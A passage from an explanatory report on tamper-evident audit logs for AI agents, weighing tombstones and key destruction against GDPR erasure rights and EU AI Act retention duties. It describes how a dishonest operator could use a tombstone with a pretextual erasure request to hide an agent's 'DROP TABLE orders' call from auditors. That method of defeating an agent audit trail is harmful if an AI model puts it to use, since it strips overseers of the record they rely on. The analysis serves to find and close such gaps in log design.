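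Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could eventually help, but leave this to future work. Such a proof can show that a statement is true, for example that an event complied with a particular rule, without revealing the data behind it.

### Erasing data from an append-only log

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Suppose the shop's agent looked up a customer's address and the log contains it. If the customer asks for erasure and the shop removes the entry, the hash stored in the next entry will no longer match any entry, so the erasure will look like tampering.

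Sharif's draft replaces a deleted entry with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the original identifier and time, gives the reason for the deletion, and stores the original entry's hash so that a checker can accept the break in the chain. However, the draft's checking procedure omits this exception and treats any mismatch as tampering.

A dishonest operator could also use tombstones to remove evidence. The shop could replace the entry for `DROP TABLE orders` with a tombstone and cite a customer's erasure request as the reason. The stored hash would still match the next entry. An auditor would see that a tool call had been there, but the draft does not require proof that a customer made the request.

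The other published approach keeps personal data out of the chain. The log contains only hashes and basic details, while the full events are encrypted and stored elsewhere. To erase an event, the operator destroys the key that decrypts it. This leaves the hash chain intact and also makes any encrypted backup copies unreadable.

In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying an event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or replace the batch key. To erase one event from a batch of 100, the shop could store the other 99 event keys separately and then destroy the batch key. But by the paper's formulas, the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so the erased event remains recoverable for as long as the shop keeps that secret. Destroying keys also doesn't affect unencrypted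 copies that an auditor has already received.

### Whether this counts as erasure

Bindschaedler and colleagues present destroying a key as a practical mechanism, but do not claim that it satisfies the GDPR. They say its legal effect depends on the jurisdiction, the operator's retention policy and whether the remaining details can still identify a person. Their short records leave the tool's name and the time readable. If the shop's agent issued only one refund on a particular morning, a record that it used the refund tool at 10:02 could identify the customer even after the event itself became unreadable.

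The hash kept in the tombstone may also reveal erased data. Somebody who knows nearly everything in an entry can test guesses for the rest against the hash, such as which of 50 customers it concerned. Sharif recommends keeping a hash of the full content because nobody can reverse it, but seems to recognise the risk when telling operators to look for personal data "even in hashed form" as they handle erasure requests. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that a tombstone removes all personal data.

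The duty to keep logs can conflict with a request to erase them. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to retain data. But Article 19 lets other laws, data protection law in particular, override that minimum. If a customer asks for erasure in the third month, it could therefore be legally unclear whether the logs must be kept.

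Sharif says the Act requires companies to retain operational logs but not personal data. But under the Act, logs for remote biometric identification systems must include the input that produced a match and identify the people who verified it, so removing all personal data would remove required information.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data that an organisation needs for a legal claim. The shop could not easily use a customer's request to justify destroying the key to the deletion entry while its own insurance claim was open. If it destroyed the key anyway, a court could penalise the shop but not recover the entry.
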